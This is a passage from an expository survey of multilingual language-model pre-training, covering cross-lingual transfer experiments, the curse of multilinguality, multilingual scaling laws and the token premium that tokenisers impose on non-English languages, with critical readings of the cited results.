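Researchers tended to choose languages that already had text or test data available. Kitaev and colleagues took nine of theirs from a parsing competition, and Ogueji and colleagues chose languages in which BBC News publishes. Finnish had the 24th-largest Wikipedia by number of articles, but Virtanen and colleagues still had to build their own topic-classification tests because Finnish had so few. Even Chang and colleagues, who covered the most languages, left out those whose only available text was the Bible. The replications therefore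 cover a good range of grammars and scripts but provide very little evidence about languages with almost no text.

Many of the tests were also translated from English. CamemBERT, FlauBERT and PhoBERT were tested on XNLI, whose test sentences are human translations from English and whose training sentences are machine translations. Antoun and colleagues trained AraBERT for reading comprehension largely on machine-translated questions from SQuAD. Translated sentences tend to keep the subject matter of the original and sometimes its phrasing, so success on them is weaker evidence of how well a model handles the language as people write it.

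Multilingual BERT beat both French models at telling apart the senses of nouns, and Le and colleagues suspected that this was because the training text had been machine-translated from English. Pre-training also helped with parsing and tagging parts of speech, and these results are more convincing because most of the sentences come from local newspapers and other native sources.

The teams also took their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, from English models. CamemBERT, FlauBERT and PhoBERT follow RoBERTa, while FinBERT and AraBERT follow BERT, including its practice of hiding 15% of the tokens. Reusing English settings probably makes the case for pre-training look weaker than it is, because settings chosen for Finnish, for example, might have worked better in Finnish. But it is still unclear whether another training objective or network would suit some languages better,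 because hardly anyone tested alternatives.

A more serious worry is that successes are easier to publish than failures. Most of these papers announce a new model, and a team whose model did worse than existing ones would have had little to report. Barkhordar and colleagues found that reviewers tend to play down work on a single language, and such reviewers would probably be even less interested in a negative result.

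Pyysalo, Kanerva and colleagues provided a partial check in *WikiBERT models* (2020). They built BERT models for 42 languages with one automatic procedure and reported results for all of them. When a parser used their vectors, the new models beat multilingual BERT on average, but in some languages they helped little or made the parser worse. By contrast, Martin and colleagues noted in 2020 that models built for up to 30 individual languages had beaten multilingual ones in almost every published comparison. Publication bias could explain this difference, but so could Pyysalo and colleagues' decision to train only on Wikipedia, which the CamemBERT experiments had shown to be a poor choice.

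However, those mixed results concern the choice between a monolingual and a multilingual model. Publication bias is a much less plausible explanation for the finding that pre-training beats no pre-training. Kitaev and colleagues reported results for every language in the competition's set, and pre-training helped in all of them. If pre-training were as likely to hurt as to help, the chance of ten gains out of ten would be about one in a thousand, although the ten languages aren't fully independent trials because they share one pre-trained model. Le and colleagues got the same result for French with the same parser.

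Unreported failures are most likely among languages with little text, where a team may have given up early or never started. Ogueji and colleagues mention one published model for such a language, a BERT for Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. Its developers warned that it was biased towards religious language because much of the text they could find was religious.

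## Training one model on many languages

AfriBERTa's training set has only 27 MB of Yoruba text, which is hardly enough to train a large model on Yoruba alone. The alternative is to pre-train one model on many languages together, in the hope that training on the languages with more text improves results in those with less, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. Google did this with multilingual BERT and announced that it didn't plan to make more single-language versions.

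### Multilingual BERT, XLM and XLM-R

Multilingual BERT has the same design as the smaller English BERT. Google pre-trained it in the same way, but on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, with one shared vocabulary of tokens. As Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) explain in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, the input has no marker showing its language, and nothing in the training pushes a sentence and its translation towards similar vectors.

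Wikipedia is much larger in some languages than in others. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, give 15.5 GB for English and 10 MB for Yoruba. Sampling text in proportion to size would give the network about 1,500 English sentences for every Yoruba one, while sampling equally from every language would repeat Yoruba's 10 MB many times.

The usual compromise is to raise each language's share of the text to a power $\alpha$ below 1 and then rescale. Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, write it like this, where $n_i$ is the number of sentences in language $i$, $p_i$ is its natural share and $q_i$ is its share in training:

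$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}},\qquad p_i=\frac{n_i}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Suppose one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%. With $\alpha=0.3$, the two powers are $0.99^{0.3}\approx0.997$ and $0.01^{0.3}\approx0.251$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.248, gives 79.9% and 20.1%. Other exponents work out as follows:

| Exponent | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
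| 0.7 | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The formula adds no new text, so at an exponent of 0.3 the network trains on each sentence in the small language about 25 times as often as on each sentence in the large one.

Multilingual BERT sampled each language in proportion to its share of the text raised to the power 0.7, which gave languages with little text more weight. XLM, which Lample and Conneau built at Facebook, used the same exponent to choose the language of each training batch. It used 0.5 to build the vocabulary, so that the tokeniser wouldn't split words in languages with little text into single letters. XLM's main version covers 15 languages.

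Lample and Conneau also tried adding translated sentences. They put an English sentence next to its French translation and hid words in both, so that the network could use *chat* to recover "cat". Connecting the two languages directly helps the network predict the hidden words, but this method requires translations, which are much scarcer than text in a single language.

XLM-R, also from Facebook, was again trained on plain text, but on far more of it. For *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues collected 2.5 TB of web pages in 100 languages and trained a network with 550 million parameters and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. They lowered the exponent to 0.3, which gave the best overall results in their tests. The switch from Wikipedia to the web helped small languages most. Mongolian, for example, went from 6 million tokens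 to 248 million.

### Fine-tuning in English and testing in another language

The standard test of transfer is XNLI (Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference). It has 7,500 English sentence pairs, split into development and test sets, with human translations into 14 other languages. The task is the same as in MNLI, with three possible labels, so random guessing gets a third right.

In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, a researcher fine-tunes a multilingual model on MNLI's 392,000 English examples and then tests it on, say, the Swahili pairs. The model has seen plain Swahili text in pre-training but no labelled Swahili example. These are some of the accuracies:

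| Model | English | French | Russian | Hindi | Swahili | Urdu | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 82.1 | 73.8 | 69.0 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| XLM, 15 languages | 83.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 64.6 | 63.4 | 71.5 |
| XLM with translated sentences | 85.0 | 78.7 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 75.1 |
| XLM-R | 89.1 | 84.1 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 80.9 |
| English RoBERTa, test sentences machine-translated into English | 91.3 | 82.9 | 78.3 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 77.8 |

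Multilingual BERT did much better than guessing in Swahili, but scored 32 points lower than in English. XLM-R reduced that gap to 15 points. A smaller XLM-R with 270 million parameters averaged 76.2%, so the larger network accounts for only about a third of XLM-R's improvement over multilingual BERT.

The last row of the table is a useful check. Translating the test sentences into English and giving them to an English model worked better than any of the multilingual models before XLM-R. Early zero-shot transfer was therefore more of a scientific surprise than a practical advance, at least for languages with decent machine translation. (XNLI may flatter the translation method, because its sentences were English to begin with.)

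These experiments also weren't strictly zero-shot, because researchers used labelled development sets in the other languages to choose which version of a model to test, as Conneau and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why transfer works without translations

Pires and colleagues tested how well multilingual BERT transferred part-of-speech tagging from one language to another. After fine-tuning on Urdu alone, the model tagged 91% of Hindi words correctly, although Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. This is about the easiest case possible, since everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same language. After fine-tuning on English, the model tagged 87% of Bulgarian words correctly but only 49% of Japanese words.

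They also looked at how the model arranges sentences internally. They took 5,000 English sentences with German translations, computed a vector for each sentence, and averaged the differences between the English and German vectors. Adding this average to an English sentence's vector should give a point near the vector of its German translation. In most layers, the German sentence nearest that point was the correct translation more than half the time. The network must therefore arrange sentences in the two languages in roughly parallel ways.

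Pires and colleagues suggested that shared tokens cause this. Numbers, web addresses and many names look the same in different languages, and each has one vector in the model. If "2018" often appears near "year" in English and near *año* in Spanish, training might move the vectors for those two words closer together, and then the vectors for their neighbours too.

K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. They replaced every character in English Wikipedia with a different one from far away in the character table. The result, which they called Fake-English, has exactly the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language. They pre-trained BERT models on pairs of languages, fine-tuned them on English or Fake-English, and tested them on XNLI in the other language:

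| Tested on | English | Fake-English | Fake-English, word order shuffled in both languages | Fake-English, other language reduced to random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 36.3 |

Removing every shared token lowered scores by at most 1.4 points. In named-entity recognition, where shared tokens should help most, removing them made a statistically significant difference only for Russian, where F1 fell from 57.1 to 54.2.

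The last two columns concern other possible causes. Random words drawn at their natural frequencies gave results close to chance, so matching words by frequency isn't enough for transfer. Shuffling the word order in pre-training lowered the results considerably, and K and colleagues concluded that languages need similar structure for transfer to work. But shuffling also makes each language harder to learn on its own, so some of the loss would have occurred without transfer between languages.

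The evidence from real languages on word order is also weaker than Pires and colleagues suggest. They grouped languages by whether the verb comes before the object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Tagging accuracy was 82% for transfer between verb-before-object languages and 67% for transfer from those languages to verb-after-object ones. But it was only 64% for transfer between verb-after-object languages, when it should have been higher than 67% if shared word order were the main factor. The first group is mostly European, while the second includes Basque, Japanese, Tamil and Turkish, which have little else in common.

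Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, went further and removed joint training as well:

1. They pre-trained a BERT model on English Wikipedia.
2. They froze the network's layers and learned new token vectors for another language from that language's Wikipedia.
3. They put the English token vectors back and fine-tuned the layers on labelled English examples.
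4. They swapped in the other language's token vectors and tested the model in that language.

This method averaged 67.8% on XNLI, against 71.1% for models pre-trained on English and the other language together with separate vocabularies. After two adjustments, including separate vectors for word positions, it reached 70.0%. Although the model's layers had learned only from English, they worked almost as well for other languages as those of the jointly pre-trained models.

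Artetxe and colleagues suspected that XNLI might be too easy, so they had professional translators put 1,190 SQuAD questions and their paragraphs into ten languages. On this test, called XQuAD, the basic method had an average F1 of 61.1, compared with 67.0 for joint training. Adding small trainable modules for each language raised the basic method's average to 66.8. The jointly trained models had done slightly better with separate vocabularies than with shared ones.

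Transfer does not require a shared vocabulary, though one may still help. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) found strong transfer between English and a version of it in another script, but the lack of shared tokens reduced transfer more when the two languages also differed in word order. *Overlap-based Vocabulary Generation Improves Cross-lingual Transfer Among Related Languages* (2022) describes a tokeniser that favours tokens common to several languages, which improved transfer from languages with more text to related languages with less.

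*Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) notes that studies of real languages tend to find that transfer correlates with shared tokens, whereas experiments with artificial languages find that sharing tokens has almost no effect. A likely reason is that real languages that share many tokens, such as Spanish and Portuguese, usually also have similar grammar. The artificial language Fake-English separates the two factors, so it is better evidence about the cause.

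### The languages served worst

XNLI covers only 15 of multilingual BERT's languages, and most of them are large. Wu and Dredze tested 99 on finding names, fine-tuning on labelled data in each language. They compared the model with published results from a system that didn't use BERT:

| Size of Wikipedia | Languages | Examples | F1 without BERT | F1 with multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
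| 6–11 MB | 4 | Yoruba, Sicilian | 93.1 | 82.2 |
| 11–22 MB | 6 | Malagasy, Sundanese | 91.6 | 81.3 |
| 22–44 MB | 19 | Irish, Mongolian | 83.2 | 77.4 |
| 177–354 MB | 15 | Greek, Thai | 84.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.7–1.4 GB | 7 | Arabic, Dutch | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| Over 11 GB | 1 | English | 91.8 | 84.6 |

The first three rows contain the 29 languages with the least text, and the older system did better in 22 of them. Wu and Dredze therefore warned against relying on multilingual BERT alone for such languages. Multilingual BERT also did badly in English, presumably because English shared the network with 103 other languages.

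These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A program labelled the names automatically from Wikipedia, and the older system came from the group that created the dataset. That system scored 99.4 in Chechen, far above its 91.8 in English, which suggests that some of the small test sets are repetitive and easy. AfriBERTa's large gain in Yoruba, on a different test of the same task, also suggests that pre-training can help a language of that size.

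Wu and Dredze also tested whether small languages would do better with their own models. They trained separate BERT models on Mongolian and Yoruba, with several settings, and the best scores were 58.9 for Mongolian and 80.2 for Yoruba. Multilingual BERT had scored 64.7 and 80.5. Adding a larger, related language to the training text helped a little. An Afrikaans model scored 90.9, and one trained on Afrikaans and Dutch scored 91.9. The small languages therefore did badly because they had too little text, and sharing a network had improved their results slightly.

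Conneau and colleagues report that BERT models pre-trained only on Swahili or Urdu Wikipedia did about as well on XNLI as networks that started from random weights. When they pre-trained on a larger collection of web pages instead, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.8% in Swahili and from 57.3% to 65.1% in Urdu. Pre-training can thus give almost no benefit when text is scarce, and more text in the same language can fix this.

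### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages to a model of fixed size improves its performance up to a point, then lowers it because each language gets a smaller share of the model's capacity. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality.

"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" showed that adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually lowers its accuracy. It compared models of BERT's size pre-trained on Wikipedia in between 7 and 100 languages. The same seven languages were always included, so the scores are comparable. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved results, especially for Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, results got worse for all the languages, and average XNLI accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

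To check that capacity was the problem, "Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" widened the network as it added languages. A wider model with 30 languages matched the one with 7, but an even wider model with 100 languages still lagged behind. The paper attributes this to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 tokens however many languages shared it. With total parameters held constant, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

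Capacity can't be the whole explanation, however, because each language also gets a smaller share of the training when a model covers 100 languages instead of 7. The model may have lost some of the 4.1 points because it was trained on less French and Swahili.

Tyler Chang, Catherine Arnett and colleagues separated these effects better in 2024 by training small models in about 250 languages. For a language with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as increasing its own text by up to a third. It helped most when the languages had similar grammar, and shared vocabulary added little. Performance on languages with plenty of text consistently got worse. But the largest model had only 45 million parameters, so it was unclear how far these results applied to modern models.

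### How much bigger a multilingual model has to be

The largest attempt to measure the curse is by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They ran 774 training experiments with causal models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using a web collection in more than 400 languages. From these they derived scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text:

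$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid. $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the experiments. The new part is $D_{\text{eff}}$, the effective amount of text for a target language $t$:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=S(D_t)+\sum_i\tau_i\,S(D_i)+\tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}})$$

Each $\tau$ is an exchange rate. If Spanish has a $\tau$ of 0.2 for Portuguese, 10 billion tokens of Spanish are worth 2 billion tokens of Portuguese. The function $S$ discounts repeated text. Up to the number of unique tokens available, $U$, every token counts in full. After that,

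$$S(D)=U\left[1+\frac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, for instance, training on the same text three times is worth about as much as training once on 2.3 times as much new text. However often the text is repeated, this multiple never exceeds three. This matters for small languages, where training soon has to repeat text.

The formula predicted loss more accurately when it used separate exchange rates for individual languages. It then explained 82% of the variation in loss on language mixtures that the researchers had not used to fit it, compared with 66% when it treated all the other languages alike.

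Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps each of the others, which gives a 38 by 38 matrix with 1,444 entries. They first trained a model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. They then trained another on equal parts of the target and a second language, and counted the tokens $b$ it needed to reach the same loss:

$$\text{transfer score}=2-\frac{b}{42\text{ billion}}$$

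If the second language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main version of the matrix, followed by French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian helped each other, but transfer often went only one way. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost uncorrelated with how much the other helped it. Most pairings did some harm, with an average score of −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones.

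Longpre and colleagues take the effect of script as evidence that shared tokens are a main cause of transfer. That is hard to reconcile with the Fake-English experiment, in which changing only the script had almost no effect. Besides their letters, languages that use the Latin alphabet share borrowed words and much of what people write about online. The matrix is also less exact than it looks, because the researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training runs, though the estimates fit well.

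For the curse itself they fitted a second formula, where $K$ is the number of languages and $D_t$ is the amount of text in each one:

$$L=L_\infty+A\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{a}}+B\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\,b}}$$

The positive exponent means that a model must be larger to cover more languages, and the negative one means that it needs less text in each language, because text in the other languages also helps it learn. To cover four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

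The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text, so it rises by a factor of 3.84. Training four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times as much computation as the original model. Sharing therefore saves only about 4% of the computation, and everyone who uses the shared model must run a larger network. The main benefit of sharing is that it requires less text, which is scarce in small languages.

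However, Longpre and colleagues assumed in this formula that every language has the same amount of text, and they ignored the effect of repeated text. The experiments behind it covered at most 50 languages. A developer who wants to add languages with 10 MB of text each can't rely on it.

They also compared two ways of building a model for one language. Continuing to train a multilingual model worked better at first, but a model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Very few languages have that much text. FinBERT used 3.3 billion tokens.

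### Whether the number of languages matters

In the same month, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. English always made up 40 billion of these, and the rest came from between 25 and 400 other languages. They tried two ways of dividing the rest, the natural shares and a version of the sampling formula with an exponent of about 0.3, as in XLM-R. The loss on English was:

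| Languages | Natural shares | Small languages boosted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

When each language kept its natural share of the training text, going from 25 to 400 languages made no difference to performance on English, and performance on the other languages already in the mixture stayed about the same. When small languages were given a larger share, performance on English got slightly worse, and the loss on other languages rose by up to about 0.1. That loss rose less when the researchers kept the amount of text in the existing languages fixed.

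Foroutan and colleagues blame the curse of multilinguality less on the number of languages than on the limited capacity of models and, when training gives small languages extra weight, the poor quality of much of the text in those languages.

The result with natural shares is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers added languages in order of size, starting with the largest. The last few hundred of the 400 languages contributed so little text that they could hardly have interfered with the others, and the model can't have learned much about them.

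Poor text quality is a plausible explanation for the loss, since web text in small languages often includes mislabelled pages and machine translations. But giving small languages more weight in training also means repeating their text more and using less text from large languages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss was due to bad text. Comparing cleaned and uncleaned text in the same languages would be more convincing.

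The two studies seem to conflict because Longpre and colleagues found that the number of languages affected the loss more than model size or total text did. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how they divided the text. They gave every language an equal share of a fixed total, so a model with 50 languages was trained on a fiftieth as much text in each language as the monolingual model they compared it with. Foroutan and colleagues gave new languages only a very small share.

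Both papers conclude that limited capacity causes part of the loss. They also found that a model can keep its performance in one language as others are added, provided it still trains on enough text in that language.

English combined well with other languages in both studies. When Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English until it made up 60% of the total, performance in the other languages hardly fell. It did fall when the total amount of text was fixed and English replaced text in the other languages until it made up half or more. For Slavic languages, English helped about as much as Russian did until one of them made up more than half the training text, and using both worked best.

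### Foreign text in English corpora

All these comparisons assume that researchers know which languages a model was trained on. In 2022, Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer examined the text collections used to pre-train well-known English models, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and found other languages in every collection. These languages usually made up less than 1% of the text, but in the largest collections that amounted to hundreds of millions of tokens.

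Language detectors make mistakes, and a page that is mainly English can include a paragraph of Spanish, so text filtered for English can still contain other languages. If half a percent of the 34 billion tokens in T5's standard pre-training were not English, that would be 170 million tokens. This is more than the 134 million tokens of English with which T5 had kept over 90% of the benefit of pre-training, although the foreign text would be spread over many languages.

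Blevins and Zettlemoyer also tested the supposedly English models in other languages. The more text in a language a model's training data had accidentally included, the better the model tended to do in that language. They concluded that no model pre-trained on a large scale is truly monolingual.

This weakens the interpretation that the transfer in Artetxe and colleagues' experiment came from abstractions the network had learned from English alone. Their frozen layers were trained on English Wikipedia, which quotes other languages, and the other Wikipedias quote English, so some of the transfer may have come from these fragments. The Fake-English experiment doesn't have this problem, because K and colleagues changed the foreign words in English Wikipedia along with everything else.

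BERT, RoBERTa and T5 were therefore not trained only on English text, but "English-only" is still a fair description of how their developers evaluated them, apart from T5's three translation tasks. Even if the training text includes a few paragraphs of Finnish, someone has to test the model in Finnish to find out how well pre-training works in that language.

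## Measured differences between languages in current systems

Developers now train a single model on dozens or hundreds of languages, but outsiders can still measure the effects of the early focus on English. The same text takes up more tokens in most languages than in English, and models answer fewer questions correctly in some languages.

### Tokens per word and the token premium

The first difference arises in the tokeniser, before the network processes any text. To build a typical tokeniser, a program starts with single letters or bytes, finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a large sample of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new piece. It repeats this with the enlarged vocabulary until it reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. A mostly English sample therefore produces a vocabulary made up mostly of English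 words.

Tokens per word (also called fertility) is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words. The token premium compares the same text in two languages:

$$\text{premium}(\ell)=\frac{\text{tokens for a text in language }\ell}{\text{tokens for the same text in English}}$$

Suppose a tokeniser has a token for every word of "I drink water" but splits each Finnish and Hindi word in two:

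| | English | Finnish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | I drink water | Juon vettä | मैं पानी पीता हूँ |
| Words | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Tokens | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Tokens per word | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Token premium | 1 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Finnish and Hindi have the same number of tokens per word, but the premium, which compares token counts for the same content, is twice as high in Hindi. Finnish expresses "I drink" in one word, so it needs fewer words to say the same thing. Tokens per word therefore overstates how poorly tokenisers handle languages with long words, and the premium is the better guide to what users pay.

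Most providers charge by the token, so a premium of 2.67 means a bill 2.67 times as high. A model's context window is the limited number of tokens it can process at once. At this premium, a window of 100,000 tokens holds about as much content as 37,500 tokens of English. Answers also take longer, because models normally generate one token at a time.

### Premiums in recent tokenisers

*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) reported that speakers of many languages were paying more for poorer results, often in regions where people could least afford it. The extra cost has since fallen but not disappeared.

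The newest figures, for the Nordic languages, come from *The Nordic token tax*. Silfverström (2026) sent the same 3,000 sentences to twelve of the latest models from nine developers and counted the tokens each model billed. Swedish required between 32% and 68% more tokens than English, depending on the model, and Finnish required up to twice as many. The accompanying example is less convincing. In GPT-6.1's vocabulary, "meeting" is one token and the Swedish *mötet* is two, but *mötet* means "the meeting", which is two words in English.

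Other languages need far more tokens relative to English. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages and with seven tokenisers from 2023 and 2024. Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, needed up to 10 times as many tokens as English with the older tokenisers and 6.8 times as many with the newest commercial one. Indigenous South American languages needed between 1.6 and 2.7 times as many. Camara corrected for tokenisers that replace unfamiliar characters with a single "unknown" token, because a text can otherwise have a low token count when most of its content has been lost.

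CLEAR, a research coalition on language equity in AI, tested 200 languages in 2026. In one model, the language with the highest token count needed 17 times as many tokens as the one with the lowest, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026). An Indian investor quoted in the article gives the example of an AI tutor, which needs a record of a pupil's earlier mistakes and its own past explanations. If that record fills the context window sooner in one language, the teaching gets worse in that language.

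The number of speakers doesn't determine how well a system handles a language. CLEAR found that Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, did comparatively well even though Common Crawl, a web collection that many developers use for pre-training, doesn't list it. Asturian uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Italian and other Romance languages that the collection does cover. The alphabet isn't enough by itself, because Yoruba also uses Latin letters but had the highest premium of all the languages tested with GPT-4o's tokeniser in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026). Yoruba marks its tones with accents and puts dots under some letters, and these combinations are rare in European text.

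The same paper reports a premium for Bengali of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokeniser and about 4.5 with the tokenisers of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two families of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). It concludes that commercial developers have given other languages more room in their vocabularies than open-weight developers have. A broader comparison shows that this conclusion generalises too far from three tokenisers.

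Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, ran 24 tokenisers from 2019 to 2025 on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. The articles weren't translations of each other, so Chiu compared tokens per character with the English figure:

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Llama 2 (2023) | Gemma 2 (2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 50,000 | 32,000 | 256,000 | 129,000 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Hindi | 6.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
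| Japanese | 8.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Korean | 7.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Thai | 6.9 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Gemma 2, an open-weight model, does well in Hindi, as does Mistral Nemo, which scores 1.6 (lower is better). An older Mistral model with a quarter of Nemo's vocabulary scores 3.8. Vocabulary size and which languages get a share of it seem to matter more than whether the model is commercial.

These ratios compare tokens per character, not tokens for the same content, so they overstate the premium for Japanese. A Japanese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter, so a Japanese text has fewer characters than its English translation. Some of the figures also look wrong. Chiu gives 14.9 for Russian with GPT-2, but the ratio can't exceed about 10. GPT-2's tokens consist of whole bytes and a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, so Russian has at most two tokens per character, compared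 with about 0.2 for English. The other ratios are best treated as rough, though the improvement since GPT-2 is too large and too consistent to be an accident.

The paper's abstract compares figures from two different measures. It reports that GPT-2 uses 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, and that the ratio for newer tokenisers is under 4. The first figure counts tokens between spaces, and Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so a "word" may be a whole sentence. The second counts tokens per character. Between spaces, Gemma 2 still uses 26 times as many tokens in Japanese as in English. Per character, the ratio fell from 8.8 to 3.7, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the abstract's figures suggest.

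### Causes of the premium, and remedies

One explanation for the premiums is that developers build tokenisers mainly from English. To look for other causes, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, built about 7,000 tokenisers across 97 languages, each for a single language. Some languages needed many more tokens than others even when the amount of text, kind of content and vocabulary size were the same, so equalising these conditions is not enough to remove the premium.

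Vocabulary size was one of two design choices that affected the inequality between languages. Choosing a different size for each language reduced the inequality. Using a larger vocabulary for every language did not, presumably because text then took fewer tokens in all of them, including those that already needed few.

The other was pre-tokenisation, a first step in which the tokeniser cuts the text into chunks, usually at the spaces. No token can then extend across a space. The English word "researcher" can be one token, but its Vietnamese equivalent, *nghiên cứu viên*, contains two spaces and so needs at least three. Arnett and colleagues also built "superword" tokenisers, which can join pieces across spaces. These reduced the differences between languages and the number of tokens needed overall.

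Another idea is to drop the vocabulary and feed the network single bytes. Arnett and colleagues point out that this replaces one premium with another, because languages need different numbers of bytes for the same content. "I drink water" takes 13 bytes in English, 11 in Finnish and 45 in Hindi, since every Devanagari character takes three bytes. A tokeniser that used bytes alone would give Hindi a premium of about 3.5 on this sentence, higher than the 2.67 in the example above.

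Camara found that related or neighbouring languages can share a tokeniser vocabulary. A vocabulary built from Portuguese gave lower tokenisation premiums than any of the global tokenisers for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South. The premium fell by about 24% for Guarani and Quechua, although neither is related to Portuguese. This may be partly because both have borrowed many words from Spanish.

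### Whether extra tokens lead to wrong answers

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models answer less accurately in languages that cost more to process because they need more tokens per word. It used AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. The questions cover five subjects, including elementary mathematics and international law. For each combination of model and subject, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a language's accuracy from its tokens per word.

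All 50 lines slope downwards, so languages with more tokens per word tended to have lower accuracy. The estimated loss for each extra token per word ranges from 0.2 to 18.5 percentage points. The paper's text gives a range of 8 to 18 points, but about 20 of the 50 results in its table fall outside that range. After a correction for the number of tests, only 12 of the slopes are statistically significant, and none of those are for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1. The 50 results also aren't independent, because the same languages appear in all of them.

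Lundin and colleagues say that they can't establish causation. When a language has little text, it gets few tokens of its own in the vocabulary and the network learns less about it, and either could lower accuracy. Tokens per word is also harder to interpret for Zulu and Swahili. Like Finnish, they often combine many units of meaning in one word, so a high figure partly reflects the language rather than a fault in the tokeniser.

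The paper's estimate that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training is also too high for most models. Only one part of a Transformer's computation, the comparison of each token with every other, grows with the square of the text's length. At ordinary lengths, most of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the cost would be closer to double.

Chiu found a similar association on MMLU-ProX, a harder set of questions, with seven models and 11 languages. The best predictor of accuracy was the share of a language's words that the tokeniser keeps whole. The association remained after Chiu controlled for model size and the number of Wikipedia articles in each language. In English alone, no tokeniser measure predicted which of 22 models scored higher.

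To get closer to a cause, Chiu compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, which share a tokeniser and a mixture of training data. For each tenfold increase in size, accuracy rose by 34.9 points in English and 25.8 in Hindi. Across the 11 languages, this gain had a correlation of 0.91 with the share of whole words. But the tokeniser never varied, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the training data. English has more whole words than Hindi in Qwen2.5's vocabulary, and almost certainly had more training text as well. Chiu calls the evidence correlational and "partially confounded with pre-training data composition".

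Stronger evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which Mehdi Ali and colleagues trained models of 2.6 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenisers. Using an English-centred tokeniser for a model of several European languages made the model considerably worse and increased the computation needed for training by up to 68%. The effect may differ at other model sizes, and it is still unknown how much of the gap in African languages comes from the tokeniser.

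### Whether some languages are harder to model

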